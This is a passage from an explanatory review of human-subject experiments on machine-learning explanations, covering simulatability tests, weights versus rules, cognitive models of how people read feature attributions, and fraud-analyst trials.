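Later evidence makes a strong relationship between ratings and prediction accuracy less likely. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants answered five rating questions and took a forward simulation test. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy on the test (0.24 at most). *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also warns that how well people think they understand a model often differs from how well they do. A benchmark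 that collects only ratings therefore measures what people like, which may still matter to a bank, but not how well they can predict the model.

### Longer rules, new terms and arithmetic

Hase and Bansal compared existing explainers, which differ in many ways at once. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and varied one property at a time to isolate the effect of complexity. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept about 370. Most of the others were excluded for failing the practice questions.

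Each extra line in a set of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same terms in more lines had no significant effect. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version, recommends that designers of rule-based models prioritize limiting new concepts, then length.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Suppose the bank defined "financially secure" as having both income and savings. The rule "if financially secure, then approve" has one condition instead of two, so it would score better on a measure that counts conditions. Lage and colleagues' result suggests that an applicant would take longer to use it, because she would have to look up the definition.

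None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. An earlier version of the experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), did find slightly lower accuracy with longer explanations. Ratings of difficulty followed response times closely, which is some evidence in favour of ratings. However, online workers may prefer quick tasks because they earn more per hour on them.

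The form of a model matters as well as its length. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to work out by hand what a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network would predict. The models used two to five made-up features. Participants followed the branches of the tree or filled in the sums for the other two models, then predicted the output after a small change to one feature, with their earlier working in view. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly:

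| Model | Original case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get 50% on either question, and the 54% for the neural network on the changed case is not significantly better. The 64% for logistic regression is surprisingly low, because researchers commonly treat that model as interpretable and participants had the full formula and step-by-step instructions.

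Slack and colleagues also tested a complexity score, the number of operations a computer performs to make the prediction. In their example, a path five levels deep in a tree takes 17 operations and one ten levels deep takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy fell with the count for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. The networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of model type.

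### People missed more mistakes when they could see the formula

One might expect people who can predict a model to be better at noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour should come from how the researchers presented the model.

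The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000·bathrooms + $1,000·square feet − $260,000

People who saw it predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than every other group, including people who saw no formula, so a long explanation can be less useful for prediction than no explanation.

Understanding the simple model did not lead people to use it better. For ordinary apartments, they followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, even though they reported more confidence in the simple model in the first experiment. Following either model would have made their estimates more accurate.

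The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw a formula were no worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, some people got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. These results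 fit the distraction explanation and suggest that a simple warning could help when a program can detect unusual cases.

The formula had perfect local fidelity because it was the model itself. With only two features, it was also about as simple as an explanation can be, yet it made people worse at catching errors. The experiments covered one linear model and members of the public, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

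### What this means for complexity scores

These experiments partly support the idea that simple explanations are easier to use. People predicted the output of the two-feature formula better than that of the eight-feature one, and longer rules took them more time.

But none of the experiments tested entropy. Entropy also leaves out properties that made a large difference here, such as whether a term needs a definition, and it cannot compare a list of weights with a tree. If experiments with people have to validate a proxy first, the number of features has some support as a measure of how easily people can predict a linear model, but entropy has none yet.

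Neither score should be used to measure people's ability to catch mistakes. In the apartment experiments, the number of features had no strong effect on this ability, and showing people the formula reduced it.

### Is predicting the model a fair test?

Simulation has advantages over automatic measures. It can compare weights, rules and examples on one scale, which faithfulness correlations can't do, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both kinds of simulation to do this. It also penalizes an explanation that is easy to read but false, because people who believe it will make wrong predictions. Predicting a model's output is also useful in practice. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how small changes in the facts would alter it.

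The same breadth makes it hard to tell why an explanation fails to improve accuracy. The explanation may be wrong, or people may have misread it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that people can also draw different conclusions from the same explanation because they fill the gaps with their own knowledge. It proposes asking them only what follows from the explanation and excluding cases where nothing does. This reduces disagreement, but it again allows a very narrow explanation to score well.

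Forward simulation is arguably unfair to local explanations because it tests whether people can generalize from them. An explanation of why one applicant was approved isn't meant to cover the next applicant. The counterfactual test stays closer to the explained case, but for tables Hase and Bansal changed one to three features to random values. These changes can move the case well outside the neighbourhood that LIME describes, and can produce combinations of values that no real person could have.

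Hase and Bansal's students could only read, not try things out, but this is probably not the main reason for the poor results on text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let participants edit texts and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. Explanations still didn't improve their accuracy, which was only slightly better than guessing, even when the model was linear. The experiment did not include tables.

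Some researchers now use a language model as the judge, having it make the predictions instead of a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations of question-answering models this way. Plain sentences naming the most important passage raised the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while a more fluent rewriting of the attributions raised it by about 2 points. This is a cheap way to check whether an explanation contains useful information, but it doesn't measure human interpretability unless the judge makes the same mistakes as people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares its automatic judges with human participants for this reason.

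Slack and colleagues describe simulation as a lower bound, meaning that a model shouldn't be called interpretable if people can't predict it. That seems right, and the counterfactual test is close to the real task for an applicant who wants to know what would change a refusal. A loan officer who has to overrule the model when it is wrong needs a different test, because in the apartment experiments the people who predicted the model best were among those who corrected it least.

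## The 2026 Singapore studies: how people read weights and rules

Hase and Bansal measured how often people predicted a model's output correctly, but not how they reached their answers. A loan officer can correctly predict that a model will refuse a loan without reading the explanation. In 2026, three researchers at the National University of Singapore published two studies of how people reason with explanations of tabular predictions. In each, they asked students to think aloud while using the explanations, wrote a program that imitates the students' reasoning, and compared its answers with those of over 300 people online.

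In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of displaying a feature attribution against showing no explanation. Their other study, *Rules or Weights?*, compared linear formulas with decision trees.

### Bars with and without a sign

The signed display gave each feature a coloured bar, blue if the feature pushed the prediction towards one class and red if it pushed towards the other. The unsigned display, which the researchers call importance, kept the positive attributions and set the negative ones to zero. This removed the evidence against the prediction as well as the colours, so the two displays differed in more than the sign.

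The 335 participants each worked with one of three tables, cut down to five features. Adult and Wine Quality are familiar from earlier benchmarks, and in Forest Cover the task is to predict the type of forest from the terrain. LIME explained a neural network on Wine Quality and XGBoost on Adult, while SHAP explained XGBoost on Forest Cover. The classes had neutral names such as "Type 1" so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, such as what makes a good wine. After ten practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the explanation on screen and 18 without it, then repeated the whole procedure in a second session.

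| Explanation seen in practice | On screen during the test? | Adult | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Yes | 85.8% (a) | 94.7% (a) | 83.8% (a) |
| Unsigned | Yes | 80.1% (a) | 61.7% (b) | 65.4% (b, c) |
| Signed | No | 79.7% (a, b) | 56.6% (b) | 66.7% (b, c) |
| Unsigned | No | 73.7% (b) | 58.6% (b) | 69.1% (b) |
| None | No | 68.4% (b) | 58.0% (b) | 61.3% (c) |

Two results in the same column that share a letter do not differ significantly at the 5% level. On all three tables, people who saw signed bars did better than people who saw no explanation, by 17 to 37 percentage points. They also did better than people who saw unsigned bars, by 33 points on Forest Cover and 18 on Wine Quality. The 6-point gap on Adult could be due to chance.

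Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report that people who had practised with explanations stayed significantly better after the explanations were removed, but their results table gives little support for this. Only one of the six comparisons with the group that never had an explanation is significant, for unsigned bars on Wine Quality. The control groups were small, about 16 people per dataset, because the researchers assigned people to no explanation, unsigned bars and signed bars in a ratio of 1 to 4 to 2. Even an 11-point gap on Adult was not significant, so the study could have missed a real lasting benefit.

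On Forest Cover, the accuracy of people trained with signed bars fell from 94.7% to 56.6% when the bars were removed. They had probably been adding up bars without learning much about the model. Signed bars add up at least roughly to the prediction, so a reader can work it out without looking at any feature values. Hase and Bansal tested people on unexplained cases to rule out this shortcut, and the trials without bars also rule it out here. The 94.7% shows that people can read the chart, but it isn't evidence that they could predict the model's output for a new case without bars.

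### How people reached their answers

The strategies come from the think-aloud study, in which 20 undergraduates each tried two of the three displays. Everyone who saw signed bars weighed the blue bars against the red. They mostly looked at the longest bars and checked the short ones only when the total seemed close to zero. One student judged which colour there was more of.

Unsigned bars led to more varied reasoning. Some students recalled the direction of a feature's effect, for instance that high alcohol had gone with Type 2, and then added up the bars as if they were signed. Others looked for the longest bars and recalled earlier wines with similar values on those features. A few ignored the values and looked for patterns in the bars, choosing Type 1, for example, "if Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol". This strategy is unreliable because a feature's effect depends on its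 value, which the length of an unsigned bar doesn't show.

Students who had no explanation picked a few columns that seemed to separate the two types of wine, then compared each new wine's values in those columns with those of wines they remembered. Some students who had unsigned bars ended up doing the same. One of them relied on the bars at first but said that "towards the end of it I felt it didn't really make sense".

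In the online study, the program inferred each person's strategy from their answers. Depending on the table, 37% to 39% of people shown unsigned bars added them up, 18% to 37% matched cases on the most important features, 3% to 7% looked for patterns in the bars, and 22% to 35% ignored the explanation. These shares exclude the 14% of participants whose answers looked most like random guessing. People who added up the bars were the most accurate. Those who ignored the explanation were generally the least accurate, though on Wine Quality the matching and pattern strategies also did poorly.

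When signed bars were on screen, the program classified everyone except the guessers as adding them up. The program may not have included any other strategy for this case, since the students had shown only one. The students' unanimity is therefore better evidence than the program's result that signed bars make reasoning more consistent. When the bars disappeared, only 32% to 65% of people kept adding from memory, and the rest went back to comparing cases on a few fixed columns.

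### One applicant, two predictions

The choice of strategy can change the answer. At the second bank from earlier, the log-odds of repaying are −1 + 3·income − 2·debt + 1·tenure. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose log-odds are above zero. An applicant with an income of 0.8, a debt of 0.9 and a tenure of 0.1 has log-odds of −0.3, so the bank refuses her.

One loan officer sees signed Shapley values of 0.9 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.5 for tenure. The officer adds them to the average applicant's score of 0.3, gets −0.3 and correctly predicts a refusal.

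A second officer ignores the explanation and goes by income, which has been the best guide so far. This officer remembers two people, one with an income of 0.7 whom the bank approved four cases ago, and one with an income of 0.3 whom it refused in the last case. In CoAX, the pull of a remembered case is

similarity = exp(−α·d) / √t

where d is the distance between the two cases on the features the person attends to, t is the time since the person saw the remembered case, and α sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With α = 5, the approved person has a similarity of exp(−0.5)/2, or 0.30, and the refused one exp(−2.5), or 0.08. The chance of predicting approval is the approved person's share of the total, 0.30/0.38, or about 79%.

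The second officer will therefore probably get this case wrong, even though the explanation was correct. A third officer, who matched cases on whichever feature had the longest bar, would look at debt, remember heavily indebted applicants, and probably get it right. If a benchmark recorded only the answers, the second officer's mistake would count against the explanation.

### Weights against rules

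*Rules or Weights?* tests global surrogates, each a single simple model that imitates a neural network on all inputs, rather than local explainers such as LIME, SHAP or Anchors. The weights come from a logistic regression and the rules from a decision tree, and both stay the same from case to case. A loan officer could learn these weights once, whereas LIME produces new ones for every applicant. The results are therefore evidence about the two formats, and only indirectly about local explainers.

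The 340 participants worked with six features from either Wine Quality or Mushrooms, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They saw weights, rules, or a hybrid in which each explained trial showed one or the other at random. Each person did 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual ones, half of them with the explanation on screen. (The paper reports 27,600 trials, but 340 people doing 80 each makes 27,200.) The researchers chose cases on which the surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who followed the explanations perfectly would score 90% on the forward test. Another 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, failed the comprehension questions and did not take part. Refused applicants, by contrast, get explanations without having to pass a test first.

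| Test | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation on screen | Rules, 78.7% | Weights, 65.6% | < 0.0001 |
| Wine Quality, forward, explanation hidden | Weights, 72.3% | Rules, 63.9% | < 0.005 |
| Mushrooms, forward, rules only | On screen, 78.7% | Hidden, 63.9% | < 0.001 |
| Wine Quality, forward, rules only | On screen, 74.8% | Hidden, 63.9% | < 0.001 |
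| Wine Quality, counterfactual | Weights, 43.6% | Rules, 26.8% | < 0.001 |

The paper concludes that weights helped more on Wine Quality and rules more on Mushrooms. On the forward test, weights had the advantage on Wine Quality when the explanation was hidden. People who could see the tree scored 74.8%, slightly more than those using weights from memory, so the result mostly reflects how well people remembered each explanation. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, probably because a reader needs only a rough idea of which features matter and in which direction. To use a tree from memory, people have to recall the order of the questions and the cut-off for each one, and students in the think-aloud study often mixed these up.

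Rules outperformed weights on the Mushrooms dataset when the explanation was on screen. The researchers suggest this was because the relationships in that dataset are less linear and its tree was slightly smaller. Earlier comparisons of weights and rules also gave mixed results, so a bank would have to test both formats on its own data.

### Why changing a prediction was harder

In the counterfactual test, participants had to change one feature just enough to reverse the network's prediction. On Wine Quality, fewer than half of their attempts worked with either format. The researchers conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder because people have to reason backwards. That is plausible, but accuracy on the forward and counterfactual tasks is not directly comparable. Guessing scores 50% on a forward question with two answers, while a random change to one of six features need not succeed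 half the time. Participants also got no feedback on their changes.

The surrogate caused part of the failure. The researchers ran simulated participants through the same task and checked their changes against both models. On Wine Quality, changes that followed the tree reversed the tree's prediction 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2%, with standard errors of about 1 point. For simulated participants who calculated with the weights, the figures were 57.0% and 47.3%, with standard errors of about 4 points.

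The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the original cases. The smallest change that reverses the tree's prediction puts a case just past one of the tree's cut-offs, but the network's boundary may be elsewhere. Even someone who understood the tree perfectly could therefore fail to reverse the network's prediction. A fidelity score calculated only on the original cases would not reveal this mismatch, although advice about what to change depends on how closely the tree matches the network near these boundaries.

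### How well the simulated people match real ones

Both programs are cognitive models, which imitate the steps of a person's reasoning as well as the answer. For each person and session, the researchers fitted CoAX by searching for the values that best reproduced 18 answers. These values set how sharply similarity falls with distance, how easily the person forgets a case, how many features they compare and how strongly a total sways them. The researchers then kept the strategy with the best fit.

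The program in *Rules or Weights?*, called CoXAM, also chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = chance of a right answer − γ × expected time

where γ is the cost of a second's thought. On Wine Quality with the explanation on screen, simulated people who judged the weights by eye were right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds. Those who followed the tree were right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. The tree is the better choice for anyone to whom a second is worth more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. In the hybrid condition, CoXAM did prefer the tree. However, the times depend on assumptions from earlier research, such as one second to read an item and two to do a sum, so this preference is a prediction about people and not a measurement of them.

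The simulated groups resemble the real ones quite closely. The CoAX paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between simulated and human accuracy, though the correlation calculated from the printed averages for all 15 combinations of table and condition is about 0.95. On Adult, the simulated people were 3 to 8 points less accurate than the real ones in every condition. CoXAM's correlation was 0.91 on the forward test, with a typical error of 1.8 points, and 0.72 on the counterfactual test, with a typical error of 5.5 points.

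Neither program is nearly as good at predicting what one person will answer. The researchers use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each adjustable value:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable values, n the number of answers and L the probability that the model gives to the person's actual answers. A lower score is better. A coin-flip model has no adjustable values, so on 18 answers it scores 36 · ln 2, or 25.0.

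| Display | CoAX | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 26.7 | 27.7 | 25.0 |
| Unsigned | 25.8 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| Signed | 25.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 25.0 |

The paper marks CoAX as the best fit in every row, but both machine-learning models score better for signed bars. The paper also leaves out the coin, which beats CoAX in all three rows. The penalty is severe with so few answers, and without it CoAX fits best. CoXAM, fitted to 40 answers per person, scores between 48.8 and 54.1, compared with 55.5 for a coin. The programs may therefore be useful for guessing how a group will do with a new chart, but they are weak evidence about how any one person thinks. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend CoAX only for forming hypotheses to test later on people.

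Language models are another cheap substitute for participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 of them adapted versions of five human experiments and checked whether they ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65. In one experiment, which used the Adult dataset and had three conditions, four models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine others scored 0.5 because they swapped two neighbouring places. Half of all possible orders of three items score at least 0.5, so that score is little evidence that a model ranks explanations as people do.

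A language model may also get the right answer without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time after seeing only the task and the class names. Always giving the correct label would have matched the classifier only 50% of the time, so the language models shared many of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed little. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also reports that some language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. CoAX's strategies at least came from watching people, and anyone can inspect them.

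### Do lists of weights overload readers?

Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that feature attributions are too demanding for people without training. Reading a long list of weights means comparing and adding numbers, which takes slow, deliberate thought, and people can hold only about five to nine items in mind. Readers who can't keep up may trust the explanation because it looks rigorous. They would rather begin with prototypes, typical examples of each class, because people naturally judge a new thing by its resemblance to a familiar one. Karolczak and Stefanowski would then show feature weights for cases that look wrong.

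They concede that a complete example from a wide table can also overload the reader, so they favour "prototypical parts", small groups of features with a range for each. For example, an income between $15,000 and $25,000 together with a debt above $5,000 could represent financial instability. A reader could recognize this as one idea instead of adding up two weights.

CoAX's simulations seem to contradict the claim about overload. Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the number of features from one to nine on Wine Quality and Forest Cover, with 100 simulated people in each condition. As features were added, accuracy fell without an explanation, fell less with unsigned bars, and rose with signed bars.

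This is a weak answer to the objection, because the program contains almost no mechanism for overload. When signed bars are on screen, it can add them all up, and a longer list doesn't tire it or make a mistake in the sum more likely. More bars give it a more complete total, so accuracy rises, as expected. The simulation also stops at nine features, the upper end of what people can supposedly hold in mind, so it doesn't test the dozens of weights that worry Karolczak and Stefanowski.

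Experiments with people also cover only short lists. In *Rules or Weights?*, showing six weights instead of three made no significant difference, nor did using a three-level tree instead of a two-level one. But in the apartment experiments, people given an eight-feature formula predicted the model's output less accurately than people given no formula. The two results may be compatible if the main difficulty is arithmetic. A formula leaves the multiplication to the reader, while a signed bar shows the result, and adding eight bars by eye is much easier than doing eight multiplications.

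Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite the apartment experiments as evidence against feature weights. But even the two-feature formula made people worse at catching the model's mistakes, so information overload can't fully explain the result. A prototype might have distracted people from the apartment just as much.

Some direct evidence supports using examples to explain predictions on tabular data. In an experiment on the Adult dataset that Kenny and colleagues used as a reference, people predicted income with or without advice from a model. Those who saw the advice with the most similar past cases did best, followed by those who had no advice, and then by those who saw the advice with feature weights. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which reports the original experiment, gives one reason. When the model had been wrong about both of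 the similar cases, people took that as a warning not to trust it on the new one, and a list of weights gives no such warning.

That experiment measured how well people used advice rather than how well they could predict the model, and it used whole rows instead of prototypical parts. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, prototype explanations had no significant effect on accuracy for tabular data. Karolczak and Stefanowski ran no experiment, and they acknowledge that the cognitive benefits of prototypes are largely unproven in practice.

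Prototypical parts also look a lot like rules. "Income between $15,000 and $25,000 and debt above $5,000" could be an anchor, except that a prototypical part is supposed to come from how the model groups its inputs. People who read it as a rule may have trouble remembering its cut-offs, as the participants in Singapore did with decision trees. Calling it "financial instability" could make it easier to remember, but Lage and colleagues' results suggest that a new term would slow readers down. A fairly simple experiment could settle this by showing some participants signed bars and others the same information as a named group of features, then testing everyone on new applicants with the explanations hidden.

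## Whether higher fidelity helps people: a controlled experiment and trials with fraud analysts

Benchmarks give higher scores for fidelity on the assumption that more accurate explanations help people understand a model better. Neither Hase and Bansal nor the Singapore researchers could test this assumption, because the explanations they compared differed in format as well as fidelity. Researchers can test it directly by taking one kind of explanation, making it wrong by a known amount and measuring how much worse people do.

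### Explanations made wrong by a known amount

Gregor Baer and three colleagues ran such a test on 200 people for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using synthetic time series rather than tables. Each series was a jagged line of 200 points, with a peak or a valley 30 points wide added at a random place. A peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so people could not easily find the relevant one without help. A heatmap highlighted the relevant stretch but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley. Instead of using a real model, the researchers set the classes themselves and presented them as an AI's decisions, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was.

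Correctness means the overlap between the highlighted stretch and the true one. At 70%, for example, the highlight was about 9 points too far to one side and covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one correctness level. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then did forward simulation on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

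| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from 100%, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, since the interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points (1.9 to 14.2) from 85% to 70%, but by only 1.9 points from 70% to 55%, with an interval from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 3.2. Baer and colleagues had chosen 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as the smallest meaningful loss, so they could rule out a meaningful loss on this last step. They suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%.

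The flat stretch at the bottom may mean that the explanation had become nearly useless by 70% correctness, so it doesn't show that people can tolerate further errors. At 70%, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, which left almost no room to lose another 10. The share of heads in twenty coin flips has a standard deviation of about 11 points, not much below the 13.1 and 12.5 in the table, so most people in these two groups were probably guessing.

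The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many of the others stayed near 50%. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. So errors in the explanation mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use it. Only 12 of the 23 who predicted well could name the pattern when asked.

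People had little sense of how badly they were doing. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, where accuracy was barely better than chance, 37% still agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly did not correlate with it otherwise.

### What carries over to tables

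The participants couldn't check the explanation by eye, much like someone reading an unfamiliar table, so two of the findings should carry over to tables. A badly wrong explanation can leave people guessing, and people may not be able to use even a perfectly correct one. The Singapore results on tables fit the second finding. Like the heatmap, unsigned bars show where to look but not which way the evidence points, and they generally helped people less than signed bars did.

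The percentages don't apply directly to tabular data. A heatmap that is slightly off still covers most of the peak, but table columns have no equivalent of nearby pixels. If an explainer credits tenure with the effect of debt, the explanation doesn't partly highlight debt. An overlap of 85% is also not the same as a faithfulness correlation of 0.85, so we can't use this scale to predict from LIME's or SHAP's benchmark scores how well people would do.

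With signed bars, whether an error changes a loan officer's prediction depends on how close the applicant's score is to the cut-off. The second bank refused one applicant with a score of −0.3, just below its cut-off of zero. The correct contribution of debt to her score was −1.0. If the explainer reports −0.8 for debt, an officer who adds up the bars gets −0.1 and still predicts a refusal. If it reports −0.6, the officer gets 0.1 and wrongly predicts approval. For an applicant with a score of −2, neither error would change the prediction. Over many applicants, officers' accuracy should therefore fall gradually as the errors grow.

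People also know something about loans, and Hase and Bansal's students predicted an income model's outputs fairly well before they saw any explanation. A wrong explanation of a familiar table may therefore do less harm than a misplaced heatmap on a line that means nothing to the viewer. Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't tell whether the poor heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help.

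### The first fraud trial

Fraud analysts decide every day whether to approve card payments that a model has scored as doubtful, whereas predicting a model's output is nobody's job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three fraud analysts at an online retailer, using real transactions and the random forest the retailer already used. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

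The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each tree and credits every change in the prediction to the feature at that split. All three explainers used the same format, which showed the six largest contributions in red or green. The researchers chose 1,300 transactions so that half were fraudulent, and used 200 for each of the first two stages and 300 for each explainer.

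| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 points less accurate, a difference that was significant at the trial's lenient 10% threshold (p = 0.08). With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller real benefit.

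The explainers often selected different features for the same payment. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared, on average, less than a quarter of their six features, and the same feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations. The analysts rated LIME significantly lower for helping them decide quickly. Yet Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference in the analysts' accuracy between the three explainers, so any differences in fidelity had no detectable effect on how accurately the analysts decided.

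### The second trial changed the design

Jesus then joined Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, who repeated the trial with the same three analysts for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They objected that the first trial differed from the analysts' real work in several ways. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague and raised the sample to 500 transactions per condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One named random features from the model, and the other named features with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

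Accuracy treats a $10 mistake like a $1,000 one, so the team measured lost revenue instead:

regret = (0.8 · B + 3 · M) / (4 · L)

B is the total value of legitimate orders that the analysts blocked, M is the value of the fraud they missed, and L is the value of all legitimate orders. The 4 comes from counting each legitimate order once for the sale and three times for the customer's future business. A blocked customer has an assumed 50% chance of abandoning the sale and a 10% chance of never returning, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. Missed fraud costs three times the order's value. An escalated payment counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the time.

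| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
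| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy or revenue, and those from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the fake explanations and rated their information much lower, but decided about as well with them as with real ones.

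Much of the time saved with the score came from escalating fewer payments, 2.2% compared with 5.9% when analysts had the data alone. Excluding the ten-minute penalties, the average decision took about 44 seconds with the data alone, 38 with the score and 42 to 49 with a real explanation. Reading an explanation therefore added perhaps 4 to 11 seconds.

The choice of measure matters. LIME has the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest regret, although the differences in regret are not significant. Because 85% of the payments were legitimate, an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than in any row of the table. If all orders had the same value, that analyst's regret would have been about 13%, worse than in any row.

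### Why the two teams disagreed

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the design, and the change in the fraud rate does explain part of the difference. If the analysts in the first trial had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate payments, but only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, almost the same as in the second trial, and 78% to 81% with explanations. The first trial would then not have found that analysts decided best without any help from the model.

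The same calculation gives 72% for the score alone, compared with 82% in the second trial, so the fraud rate doesn't explain the whole difference. Analysts used to seeing 15% fraud may have judged badly when half the payments were fraudulent. Chance is also a plausible cause, since the first figure comes from only 200 transactions.

The two trials' results on explanations differ less than the second team suggests, as neither trial established that explanations improve decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the first trial found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that trial, reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

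Both trials relied on three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have made them faster in the later conditions. Practice can't explain why they slowed down when explanations were added, but it may have made the fake explanations, which came last, look better than they were. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked every one. The analysts also got no feedback during the trial, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

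### Fidelity scores and what people report

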